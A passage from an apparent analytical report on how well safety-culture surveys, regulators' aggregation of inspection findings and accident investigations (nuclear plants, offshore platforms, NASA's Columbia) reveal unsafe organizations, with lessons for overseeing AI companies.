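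An accident can also lower a survey score, because staff lose confidence after it, and that would produce a correlation even if culture had no effect on accidents. If this were the whole explanation, studies that looked back at earlier accidents should have found the stronger correlation. Clarke's analysis found the reverse, with an average correlation of .22 in 25 studies that looked back and .35 in six that surveyed staff first and then tracked accidents. But six studies are not many, and Neal and Griffin, who followed work groups for five years, found that climate did not predict the following year's accidents. A better climate did predict more motivation and safer behaviour, and safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year. This can happen when a cause works through several weak links. If climate and behaviour correlate at .5, and behaviour and accidents at −.3, a simple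 chain gives a correlation of only −.15 between climate and accidents, which is hard to detect.

### The survey of 63 nuclear sites

Morrow and colleagues ran one of the best tests of whether survey scores predict an organization's performance. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 nuclear sites, 97 percent of those then operating in the United States, were invited to take a safety culture survey. Nearly half responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers cut the survey from 110 statements to 60 and compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to study this way, so the measures covered lesser problems, such as unplanned shutdowns and human errors, as well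 as inspectors' findings and how often staff took concerns to the regulator.

The published figures imply that only about 6 percent of the variation in individuals' overall scores came from differences between sites. The rest came from differences among people at the same site, so one employee's general impression was almost useless for telling a good plant from a bad one. Averaging the scores of about 46 people per site cancelled out enough of the individual variation to make the sites comparable. AI companies may differ from one another more than American nuclear plants, which share a regulator and much of their training, but the result is still a reason to seek many people's impressions rather than one person's. It doesn't weaken an insider's report of a specific event, since a single witness may be enough for that.

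The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. These correlations ranged from −.26 to −.45, so sites with better scores tended to have less trouble. Chance alone would probably have produced one or two significant results in 22 tests, so 13 is far too many to attribute to chance, even though several of the measures overlap.

The table gives seven of the measures. An asterisk marks a significant correlation. The last two columns show how much of the variation between sites the nine factors together explained, with the adjusted figure in brackets.

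| Measure | Correlation, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 | Variation explained, 2010 | Variation explained, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | −.37* | −.27* | 24% (12%) | 20% (6%) |
| Concerns taken to the regulator | −.21 | −.36* | 52% (43%) | 48% (39%) |
| Recurring problems identified by inspectors | −.23 | −.26* | 41% (31%) | 18% (4%) |
| Human error rate | −.36* | −.22 | 30% (18%) | 13% (−2%) |
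| Chemical impurities | −.27* | −.45* | 25% (12%) | 27% (15%) |
| Lost power production | −.11 | −.31* | 9% (−7%) | 24% (11%) |
| Industrial accident rate | .01 | −.25 | 15% (0%) | 23% (10%) |

The adjustment matters because, with only 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers in place of the nine factors would "explain" about 15 percent of the variation on average. The adjusted figure corrects for this, and a value of zero or below means the factors did no better than random numbers would. Morrow and colleagues emphasized that the factors accounted for 23 to 52 percent of the variation in 2010, a range that covers nine of the 11 measures. After adjustment, the range for those nine is 10 to 43 percent. For 2011, five of the 11 adjusted figures are about zero or negative.

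Morrow and colleagues concluded that the survey was more strongly and consistently related to performance in the same year than in the next. That is true of the nine factors taken together, but less clear for the overall score, whose average correlation with the 11 measures was about −.26 in 2010 and −.27 in 2011. The bigger problem is that the results varied from measure to measure. Only three measures correlated significantly with the overall score in both years: shutdowns, chemical impurities, and inspectors' findings about how a site identified and fixed its problems. Someone who had picked a single measure in advance could easily have concluded that the survey worked or that it didn't, depending on the measure.

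The nine factors did best at predicting how often staff took concerns to the regulator. Employees who distrust their managers are likely both to give low scores and to go to the regulator, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The overall score did not correlate significantly with the industrial accident rate in either year, although the 2011 correlation of −.25 only just missed significance. Two of the nine factors did correlate significantly with the accident rate in 2011. That rate counts injuries that keep people off their normal work, so it may have little to do with how well a site runs its reactor.

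### What a correlation of .3 is worth

A correlation of .3 between good scores and good performance is typical of this research. To turn it into a likelihood ratio, assume that scores and performance both follow bell curves and are related in the simplest way, which statisticians call a bivariate normal model. If a site's score is below the median, the probability that its performance is also below the median is

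$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.3)}{\pi} \approx 0.60$$

Without the survey, the probability would have been 50 percent. In this model, 60 percent of below-median performers and 40 percent of above-median ones have below-median scores, so such a score has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 1.5$$

Even the strongest correlation in the nuclear study, .45, would give a ratio of only about 1.9. The study's 63 sites are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the sample correlation is .3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .06 to .51.

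Very low scores are more informative. Under the same model, a site scoring two standard deviations below average, worse than about 98 percent of sites, has a 24 percent chance of being among the worst tenth of performers. The chance for a randomly chosen site is 10 percent, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.8. Such a low score would justify inspecting the site but not closing it, since about three out of four such sites would not be in the worst tenth.

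All these figures depend on comparison with other sites. The average score in the nuclear survey was 5.61 out of 7, and Morrow and colleagues stressed that nobody has established a threshold for a healthy culture. If an AI company announced that its staff had scored it 5.6 out of 7, the public would learn very little, because there are few comparable companies and no shared survey. The company could make its score more useful by asking the same questions every year, publishing each team's results, and letting an outside body run the survey at its rivals too.

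### Snorre Alpha and the Dutch helicopter squadron

Researchers surveyed the safety culture of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, in 2003. On 28 November 2004 (Equinor Industriminne), the platform had a gas blowout that could have destroyed it. The safety researcher Stian Antonsen later compared the survey with the investigations of the blowout. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports that he found the survey misleading, because its description of the platform was the opposite of the investigators'.

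*Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) describes how Statoil prepared to reuse a damaged well. The planners decided to open a plug that held back high-pressure gas before pulling out a pipe that covered holes in the well's casing. They considered the two steps separately and missed that the combination would expose the holes to the gas. A meeting about the risks was due on 19 November, eight days after the plan's approval. But the drilling rig became available early, so work on the well started that day and Statoil cancelled the meeting. The operations unit had made production its overriding goal and suppressed employees' critical remarks about controlling the well. Gas soon surrounded the platform, though it did not ignite, and about 35 people stayed aboard to regain control.

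The culture may have changed after the survey, because Statoil had taken over the platform only in 2003, as its third operator in four years, and was also changing the drilling contractor. The survey could also have missed the problem because the critical weakness was in the planning, and the platform's drilling staff had little part in that. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credited the recovery to the crew's skill, experience and trust in one another, so high marks from that crew might have described the crew accurately without reflecting the planning. A record of the cancelled risk meeting would have been much better evidence than the score, and Schein's method of comparing what people do with what they profess would have led an assessor to it. An employee worried about haste can give an outsider the same kind of evidence by recording the date, the decision and the safeguard that somebody skipped.

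Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a case with a much shorter gap. They surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force in September 2013, and 31 of its 76 members replied. For each of 28 topics, respondents read five descriptions of a workplace in random order and chose the one most like their own, instead of using the usual scale of agreement. The descriptions ranged from "pathological", where people care only about not getting caught, to "generative", where safety is part of everything they do. Most answers were near the generative end. For instance, 87 percent chose the highest level for authority to act on their own judgement of safety.

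In October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing after a training flight. The crew had decided that the parking spot they were offered was too tight and chosen another, without a marshaller to guide them. The co-pilot saw the post but did not mention it. Investigators found distraction, poor communication and departures from standard radio calls, although the survey had suggested that people in the squadron were open and monitored one another carefully. Some apparent strengths contributed to the accident, since the crew were using the freedom to decide that the survey had rated highly. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the assessment had predicted the opposite of what happened.

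That conclusion goes too far. Inverse prediction would mean that high-scoring squadrons have more accidents than low-scoring ones, which data from one squadron can't establish. The survey also contained a warning, since 39 percent of respondents placed learning from safety reports at the lowest level, at which nothing changes. The investigators noted that a similar accident had happened three years earlier. The researchers compared the two sources by placing each of the investigators' findings on the ladder, and some placements are doubtful. For example, they counted the training manual's requirement of five metres' clearance as a sign of a middling attitude to rules, though it shows nothing about the squadron's attitudes. The survey also described a whole squadron, while the investigation described one crew on one afternoon and was written by people who knew the outcome and so were open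 to hindsight bias.

The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion, that regulators should keep looking for problems even when a workplace scores well on a survey. In one case, people rated their own workplace highly on a carefully designed survey with few obvious right answers, and their responses gave no hint of the poor communication that contributed to an accident a few weeks later.

### Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon

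BP's refinery at Texas City exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Its manager had hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to survey the site's safety culture, and it had reported in January. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report, the consultants wrote that they had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real for so many hourly workers. Staff blamed understaffing and pressure for production, among other things.

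This was a far more useful warning than a low average score would have been, because managers learned from it what the workers feared and why. It deserves less credit as a prediction, because workers had already died at the refinery in 2004 and the accident record alone was reason to worry. But the survey did prove that the site's management knew, two months before the explosion, how frightened the workforce was. A consultant's report on the whole site, ordered by the site's own manager, was also much harder for BP to dismiss than the same warning from one employee, whom it could have called a malcontent.

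The evidence from the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, was more mixed. The inspection company Lloyd's Register surveyed Transocean's workers in March 2010, a month before an explosion on the rig killed 11 people. In July, The New York Times reported that some workers feared reprisals for reporting problems and thought drilling took priority over maintenance. But the surveyors also considered the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. The complaints looked more important after the explosion, but if the well had held, a reader might reasonably have given more weight to the praise.

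These four cases cannot establish how well surveys predict accidents. Suppose 50 sites with low scores each have a 3 percent chance of a serious accident in any year, and 50 sites with high scores each have a 2 percent chance. The survey is then modestly useful. Over ten years, the low-scoring sites would have about 15 accidents on average and the high-scoring sites about ten. A sceptic could publish ten accurate case studies of surveys that failed, and an enthusiast could publish 15 of surveys that gave warning. Both would leave out the 975 or so site-years without a serious accident, which are needed to calculate how much a low score raises the risk.

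## How regulators build a case about culture before an accident

Regulators who can inspect a workplace can also use the small faults they keep finding as evidence. At a nuclear plant, a technician might follow an out-of-date procedure, or a repair might wait for months. One such fault proves almost nothing about the organization, but if inspectors trace ten of them to the same habit, such as supervisors letting people skip steps when a job runs late, the habit becomes hard to deny. Combining minor findings to reveal a pattern is called aggregation. The NRC has used it to oversee safety culture since 2006, and auditors do something similar with control deficiencies.

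### Davis-Besse and the decision against surveys

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking cooling water had corroded through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a layer a quarter of an inch thick. Lochbaum (2017), who worked for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island if that layer had broken. He wrote that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection of the lid because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. The NRC had thought so highly of the plant that it had moved inspectors' time to other sites.

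Investigators concluded that a weak safety culture was the root cause, and an NRC task force found that the agency's existing checks had missed the problem. According to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), the agency's commissioners in 2004 rejected both a regulation on safety culture and a routine inspection of it, and told staff to learn more about culture from the inspections they already did.

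They also ruled out surveys of plant workers. The NRC's *Safety Culture Initiative Summary Results* (2005) reproduces the instruction to rely on inspectors' observations and other available indicators, and to develop tools based on "more objective findings". Chairman Diaz had a similar concern about a later staff plan, writing in *Chairman Diaz' Comments on SECY-05-0187* that parts of it would add "unnecessarily subjective elements" to oversight.

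There is a good case for this choice, because a plant can dispute a finding about something an inspector saw but not an average score of 5.6 out of 7. But the NRC gave up a direct way of learning what the whole workforce fears, which was the most useful thing the Texas City survey revealed. It partly made up for this by reading the surveys that plants run themselves. The NRC instructs its inspectors to look at a sample of the data, because a sitewide average can hide one unhappy department.

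### From a finding to a formal issue

A fault becomes a finding when an inspector decides it is more than minor. The NRC then rates the finding's risk as Green (very low), White, Yellow or Red. About 99 percent of the results it counts are Green. The inspector also tags the finding with the organizational weakness that contributed most to it, such as poor decision-making or a lack of resources. Inspectors have tagged about 80 percent of Green findings every year since 2007.

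Twice a year, the regional office counts the tags from the previous 12 months. From 2006 to 2015, four findings with the same tag made a theme. A theme became a formal issue only if the region also doubted that the plant was dealing with it properly. The NRC then notified the plant of the issue in a public letter and expected it to analyse the causes. If the issue kept appearing in these letters, the NRC could ask the plant to have its safety culture assessed.

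A 2014 review found that plants with formal issues did not later perform measurably worse than others, and that some plants had several issues for years without doing much about them. In 2015 the NRC raised the thresholds and dropped the test of whether it trusted the plant's response. The current rule is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which took effect in May. The table leaves out chilled work environments, which have their own rule.

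| | 2006 to 2015 | 2015 to May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors label a finding | Detailed tag | Detailed tag | Broad area only |
| Findings in 12 months that make a theme | 4 with the same tag | 6 with the same tag, or 20 in human performance, or 12 in finding and fixing problems | 20 in human performance, or 12 in finding and fixing problems |
| What makes a theme a formal issue | The NRC doubts the plant's response | The same theme at three half-yearly reviews in a row | The same theme at three half-yearly reviews in a row |

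The three reviews cover overlapping 12-month periods that together span two years. The NRC therefore opens a formal issue only after a plant has had at least 40 human-performance findings in two years.

### Choosing a threshold

Some clusters of findings arise by chance. Imagine an ordinary plant that averages one finding a year under each of 20 tags. If findings occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a particular tag reaches four:

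$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.019$$

That is only 2 percent, but with 20 tags the probability that at least one reaches four is

$$1 - (1 - 0.019)^{20} \approx 0.32$$

So about a third of ordinary plants would have a theme in any year. A plant with one real weakness that produces an average of four findings a year under one tag would have a 70 percent chance of showing at least one theme. A theme is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely at the weak plant as at an ordinary one. With a threshold of six findings, the ordinary plant would have a theme about 1 percent of the time and the weak plant 22 percent, so the ratio would rise to about 19. But the NRC would then miss nearly four out of five weak plants.

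The same arithmetic applies to an AI company employee who collects small lapses. Someone who searches many lapses for any shared cause will probably find one, so four lapses that appear to share a cause prove little. Those four are much better evidence if the employee named the suspected cause first and then recorded every launch, including those that went well.

*Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) reported that, under the higher thresholds, the NRC had opened only two formal issues since 2015, one about a chilled work environment and one about human performance. The old four-finding rule would have produced 89 themes, half of them lasting for a single review. NRC staff concluded that plants were correcting their problems without a formal issue. Some probably were, but chance clusters of findings would also have disappeared by the next review, whatever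 the plants did.

A second change made the new thresholds harder to reach than the NRC had intended. The NRC had based the thresholds on findings from 2009 to 2013, but between 2015 and 2020 the number of Green findings fell by almost 75 percent, mainly because inspectors began screening out more low-risk faults. A plant that once had 20 human-performance findings a year might then have had only five without improving.

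### Whether the tags predict trouble

The NRC sorts reactors into columns by their results. Column 1 means routine inspection, column 4 means a serious decline, and a plant in column 5 may not operate. McKenna's team used data from 2007 to 2021 to check whether column 1 plants with many tags were more likely to move to a worse column the following year. Of the plants with 14 or more human-performance tags in a year, roughly the worst tenth, 42 percent moved, compared with 18 percent of the rest. The figures for tags about finding and fixing problems were almost the same.

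If exactly a tenth of the plants were in the high group, about 20 percent of all plants moved, or odds of 1 to 4. The odds for the high group were about 3 to 4, so the likelihood ratio of a high count was about 3. A high count is therefore about as informative as an extremely low survey score, and it comes from records the regulator already has. Still, more than half of the plants with high counts stayed in column 1.

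Inspectors produce much of the evidence on both sides of this comparison, which weakens the result. A plant usually moves when the NRC gives it a White finding or worse, and a plant with more findings of any kind has more chances of getting one. A simple count of findings might therefore predict the moves as well as the tags do. The tags predicted performance problems better than they predicted risky events in general, some of which had nothing to do with how people worked.

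The NRC's own data showed a warning sign at 14 findings, but its rule requires 20, three times in a row. A regulator could reasonably start looking more closely at the lower number and wait for the higher threshold before accusing anyone.

### Allegations and chilled work environments

Inspectors checking pumps and valves seldom notice when workers are afraid to raise safety concerns. By 2023 they had used the tag for this problem, "chilled work environment", only three times. The NRC learns of it mainly through its allegations programme, which lets workers take concerns directly to the agency. Federal rules forbid plants to punish employees for raising safety concerns, and this ban is the only part of safety culture that the NRC can legally enforce.

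In the first months of 1997, the NRC received 27 allegations about the Zion plant in Illinois, which had almost 1,000 staff. Fifteen were about harassment or discrimination against people who had raised concerns. The number of allegations was the measure that the nuclear survey scores predicted best, but it is hard to interpret by itself, because it may rise when workers stop trusting their managers or when they start trusting the regulator. Interviews help regulators tell which explanation is right. At San Onofre in California, where allegations had risen sharply, nearly a quarter of the workers the NRC interviewed believed managers would retaliate against anyone who went to the agency.

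The NRC can then send the owner a public "chilling effect letter", ask for a plan, and later interview staff again. One such letter is enough to establish a theme. The low threshold makes sense because frightened workers may be hiding many other problems. At one plant, the NRC asked the owner to investigate its radiation protection department, and the owner agreed that people there were afraid to speak. A later inspection found that staff there were no longer afraid, and the department's work had not declined in the meantime.

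Millstone, in Connecticut, is the best-known case. The licence for its Unit 1 reactor prohibited moving used fuel into a cooling pool until 150 hours after shutdown, but crews frequently started earlier. They also routinely moved the whole core, although the safety studies had assumed they would move only part of it. The owner shut all three reactors in early 1996. The owner, a contractor and the NRC investigated separately, and each concluded that problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, and ordered it to hire an independent firm to oversee its programme for employees' concerns. One reactor stayed shut for more than two years, another for more than three, and the third never restarted.

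In 1997, 39 percent of Millstone's workers said they knew colleagues who had suffered for raising concerns. Consultants often ask about colleagues because people are reluctant to admit their own failings, even in a confidential survey. But hundreds of workers might all have been thinking of the same few well-known cases, so the figure is a better measure of how widely the news had spread than of how often managers retaliated. Knowing how widely it had spread is still useful to a company trying to reassure its staff.

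Workers at Davis-Besse, by contrast, did report problems, but managers did not fix them. A regulator who asked only whether people felt free to speak might have missed this. Records of when workers reported each fault and when somebody repaired it would have been better evidence, and most companies that track faults keep them.

### The 2023 review

McKenna's team concluded that the NRC's oversight of culture was highly effective for plants in column 4, mostly effective in column 3 and only partially effective in columns 1 and 2. In columns 1 and 2, inspectors recognized weaknesses but often could not get plants to act on them. This is disappointing because the commissioners had wanted a system that worked before performance declined.

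The praise for column 4 is based on five plants, none of which returned to column 3 or 4 after a full culture assessment. But plants that the NRC selects at their worst are likely to improve somewhat anyway, and the NRC also intensively inspected everything else at these five. Two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, closed permanently in 2016 and 2019, so they had little time to return to either column.

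The evidence that earlier oversight failed is more detailed. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the NRC had used every option the programme offered to address long-standing formal issues, but the improvements didn't last. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, inspectors identified two themes, and the region correctly explained why neither was a formal issue under the rules. Both plants ended up in column 4. Hindsight bias may have affected the reviews of these cases, but the letters and inspection reports prove what the NRC knew at the time.

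The team also found that the NRC had unintentionally created a gap in its oversight. Until the end of 2015, two White results in the same area of safety moved a plant to column 3, where the NRC could evaluate its culture independently. After that, it took three White results. Inspectors documented concerns about culture at Grand Gulf in Mississippi from 2016, but the plant stayed out of column 3 until it received a Yellow result in 2020. The team thought an earlier assessment might have prevented some of the trouble.

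It made three recommendations:

- let the NRC evaluate culture independently at column 2 plants when circumstances justify it;
- train inspectors better in assessing culture;
- widen the inspection procedure for chilled work environments to cover all of safety culture.

One version of the third recommendation was a culture assessment every two or three years, which would take an estimated 60 to 80 hours of inspection. The commissioners had rejected that idea in 2004. As a less time-consuming alternative, regional managers suggested raising worrying trends with plants after the NRC's quarterly reviews.

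Some staff and managers disagreed that there was a gap, arguing that the NRC had deliberately raised the threshold for all major interventions in 2015, including evaluations of culture. This is a fair reading of the rules, but the team found no sign that anyone had considered how the change would affect oversight of culture. Even if the NRC applies the same threshold to all major interventions, it can still intervene too late.

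### What the NRC has changed since

The regional managers' idea became guidance in October 2024, so the NRC should consider telling a plant's managers if findings in similar areas rise for more than one quarter. In May 2026, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) partly met the first recommendation by adding guidance on using the chilled-work procedure if inspectors identify a culture problem at a column 2 plant. The agency was already working on better training, the second recommendation, when the team reported. The third seems to have made less progress. The version of the chilled-work procedure in use in June 2025 dated from July 2021, and its title still refers only to the environment for raising concerns.

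Other changes have made the system less sensitive. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision that White results alone can no longer put a plant in column 3, however many it has. White findings that a plant identifies itself no longer count towards its column. The commissioners also replaced the 23 detailed tags with three broad areas, because inspectors and plants spent a lot of time arguing about which tag fitted. Gavrilas had recommended all three changes but acknowledged that plants might stay in column 2 too long. The NRC can still depart from its table in unusual cases.

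Gavrilas also argued that the broad areas were probably a stronger indicator of cultural problems, because they had triggered 12 themes since 2015 and the detailed tags only six. The higher count doesn't show that, since the broad areas may just produce more false alarms. The commissioners seem to have doubted the thresholds too, because they told staff to reconsider them or find another objective method.

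Regulators can only aggregate faults that somebody has found, and inspectors may also have fewer findings to count. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that new numerical thresholds let lower-risk issues leave the process sooner. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes that reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent in total, which the agency justifies by the industry's improved performance. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* notes that 90 of 95 reactors were in the best category in 2025. That is encouraging, but the NRC had also thought well of Davis-Besse when it sent inspectors elsewhere.

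### The regulator's own culture

Lochbaum argued that the NRC had the same safety culture problems it addressed at the plants it regulated. The share of NRC employees who said they could not report a suspected violation without fear of reprisal rose from 8 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2015. By comparison, 7 percent of workers at Davis-Besse in 2003 said they could not raise concerns without fear. Of the NRC employees who formally refused to endorse a document in 2013, 75 percent felt that their performance appraisals suffered for it.

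The comparison is rough, because the surveys asked different questions and the NRC intervened at Davis-Besse over a corroded reactor rather than a survey result. Figures from other government agencies would show whether 13 percent is unusual. Lochbaum's evidence about the NRC's conduct is harder to dismiss. The NRC knew about Millstone's refuelling practices and tolerated them until its own inspector general objected. An insider who takes a concern to a regulator therefore also depends on whether junior staff there can contradict their managers.

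### The Boeing panel and what an AI regulator can see

Outsiders can examine a company's safety culture without years of inspection findings, as an expert panel did at Boeing. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene the panel. Its task was to review safety management and culture at companies whose employees certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The 24 members included people from government, unions, airlines and manufacturers. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews at six company sites.

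In February 2024 the panel reported 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had policies for reporting hazards and protecting employees who reported them, but many employees did not know about the policies or found the frequently changing procedures confusing. Boeing had reorganized the unit that did certification work for the FAA, which made retaliation harder, but managers could still punish people through pay and furlough rankings. The FAA told Boeing to take the findings into account in a plan to fix its quality problems.

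Much like Schein, the panel compared what the company professed with what employees knew and did. Its finding of a disconnect is fairly strong because the policy documents and the interviews were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. The panel did not investigate particular accidents, but it knew about the crashes, and a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight the month before the panel reported. It also had no comparable study of another manufacturer. Large companies often have policies that their staff don't know about, so the disconnect is better evidence that the company had something to fix than that it was unusually dangerous.

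Both bodies had access that AI regulators mostly lack. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power reactor site, can read a plant's records of reported faults, and can withdraw its licence. The Boeing panel had legal backing and could question employees at work. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines, but it does not provide for resident inspectors in their offices. No American agency licenses AI companies as the NRC licenses reactors.

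The allegations programme would be the easiest part of the NRC's work to copy, because it needs trained interviewers and protection for those who speak, but no permanent presence at the company. Aggregating recorded faults would take longer, because inspectors have few agreed standards for recording a fault at an AI company. A regulator could start with the company's own records of incidents, shortened tests and overruled objections, and an insider could tell the regulator which records exist.

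## What accident investigations can prove about organizations

Accident investigators work backward from a disaster through wreckage, records and interviews. Their reports contain some of the most detailed accounts of unsafe organizations, and people who worry about an employer often borrow from them, for instance by saying that their workplace feels like NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Whether that comparison should persuade an outsider depends on how well the investigators proved their claims about NASA, and on how many organizations with the same faults never have a disaster.

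### Four theories of how disasters develop

The British sociologist Barry Turner read official inquiries into 84 accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that a disaster follows an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. In 1966 a tip of coal waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people. A council engineer had warned the National Coal Board in writing about the danger three years earlier. If Turner was right, someone who searched an organization's files before a disaster would find complaints, often from outsiders, that managers had dismissed, and rules that people had stopped following.

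The American sociologist Charles Perrow put more of the blame on technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. *The use of mindful safety practices at Norwegian petroleum installations* (Skjerve, 2008) explains that the parts of such a system can interact in so many ways that nobody can predict and guard against them all. The warning signs are in the design and in small mishaps where two harmless faults combined in a way no procedure covered. Perrow's theory does little to support an insider who complains of haste, because even a patient company running the same system would eventually have an accident.

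Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the idea of the normalization of deviance. Engineers find that a part behaves in a way its designers did not expect, analyse the problem, decide that the risk is acceptable and fly again. When nothing goes wrong, they come to treat the behaviour as normal and compare the next, slightly larger deviation with it instead of with the original design. This leaves a paper trail in which the accepted limit moves after each success. In Vaughan's account, nearly everyone follows the rules and sincerely believes the risk is acceptable. An investigation that treats ignored dissent as the main symptom of danger can therefore miss the problem, because there may be little dissent until very late.

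The psychologist James Reason developed the idea of latent conditions in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. On an ordinary day, an outsider could count latent conditions such as overdue repairs, disabled alarms or unfilled safety posts. But Reason thought every organization has some, so a list of them is evidence of unusual danger only if it is longer than a comparable organization's.

### From foam to culture at NASA

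The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Thirteen board members and about 120 investigators spent nearly seven months on the case, according to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* by Gehman, Barry and colleagues. The investigators found that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and that the damage let in hot gas when the shuttle returned. To test this, they fired a block of foam at a wing panel, and it knocked a hole about 16 inches across.

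*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the board's report, examines why NASA kept flying with a fault that its own design requirements prohibited. The tank was supposed to shed no debris, but photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of hand-shaped foam near where the tank was attached to the shuttle. The ramp had lost foam on at least seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures.

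The board then compared these losses with NASA's paperwork. If NASA declared a problem an "in-flight anomaly", a named part of the organization had to solve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. The table lists the six known ramp losses before *Columbia*'s last flight.

| Launch | Foam lost from the ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an anomaly, then closed it after repairing the shuttle's tiles |
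| January 1990 | The edge of a 28-inch hole | Declared an anomaly, then made vent holes in the foam |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Declared two anomalies; one office accepted the risk, another saw no safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Declared no anomaly and ordered a study, due after the next launch |

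Vaughan described this kind of paper trail. NASA later postponed the 2002 study until after *Columbia*'s planned return, so it launched two missions without knowing why the foam had come off.

At a review on 31 October 2002, managers formally accepted a written case for continuing to fly. One argument was that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. The board called this case seriously flawed, partly because the slides claimed, wrongly, that the design of the ramp had not changed. The appeal to past success was also weak statistically. Most of those flights had not lost ramp foam, as far as anyone knew, so they showed little about what a large piece would do. Only six flights had, and NASA knew about four of them. Let $p$ be the chance that a ramp loss destroys the shuttle. Six harmless losses in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time if

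$$(1-p)^6 = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.39$$

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, therefore, the record of success could not rule out a risk of more than one in three each time.

The board also compared NASA's response to the *Columbia* strike with its response to an earlier one. After debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis* in December 1988, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on a robotic arm. Staff discovered the strike on *Columbia* on the second day of the flight, as they had with *Atlantis*, but managers declined to have the crew look for damage or to request pictures from orbit. *Columbia* carried no robotic arm, but NASA could still have asked for the pictures. This comparison is fairly persuasive because nobody in 1988 knew how that flight would end either.

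Finally, the board compared what NASA told it with what it learned elsewhere. In early briefings, NASA said that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But the board's interviews revealed that people had trouble getting dissenting opinions to senior managers, even though NASA had an anonymous reporting system.

### What the board meant by "as much"

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam". It prefaced this with "In our view" and gave no threshold of probability. In the executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the board wrote instead that its report placed "as much weight" on organizational causes as on the physical one.

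The second wording is easier to defend because it is about what NASA needed to fix. The board thought that when investigators stop at the broken part and the person nearest to it, everyone mistakenly believes the problem is solved. It had good reason to think so after *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 when hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring in a joint of a booster rocket. NASA redesigned the joint. Seventeen years later a different part failed, but the board recognized the same schedule pressure, passive safety staff and tolerance of equipment that was not performing as designed.

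The phrase "as much" has no clear meaning as a measurement of causes. *Columbia* would have survived if the foam had stayed on, and that flight would not have taken place if NASA had grounded the fleet in October 2002 until it understood the problem. When an accident requires two causes, neither can be said to have contributed more.

The evidence for the two causes was also unequal. Nobody could test how events would have gone if NASA had been more cautious in the autumn of 2002. The board wrote only that managers "might have responded differently" if they had classified the October foam loss as more serious, and that the timetable for building the space station appeared to have influenced their decision. The documents prove that NASA repeatedly accepted damage it did not understand. It is reasonable to infer that it did so because of schedule pressure, but the evidence for that is weaker.

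### From past accidents to a present warning

An insider who cites *Challenger* or *Columbia* is usually making an argument like this:

1. Schedule pressure and ignored dissent came before past accidents.
2. This organization has schedule pressure and ignores dissent.
3. So this organization is at raised risk of an accident.

Several accident investigations support the first premise. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against launching in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had required the contractor to prove the launch unsafe. Investigators found similar signs at Texas City, Snorre Alpha and Davis-Besse.

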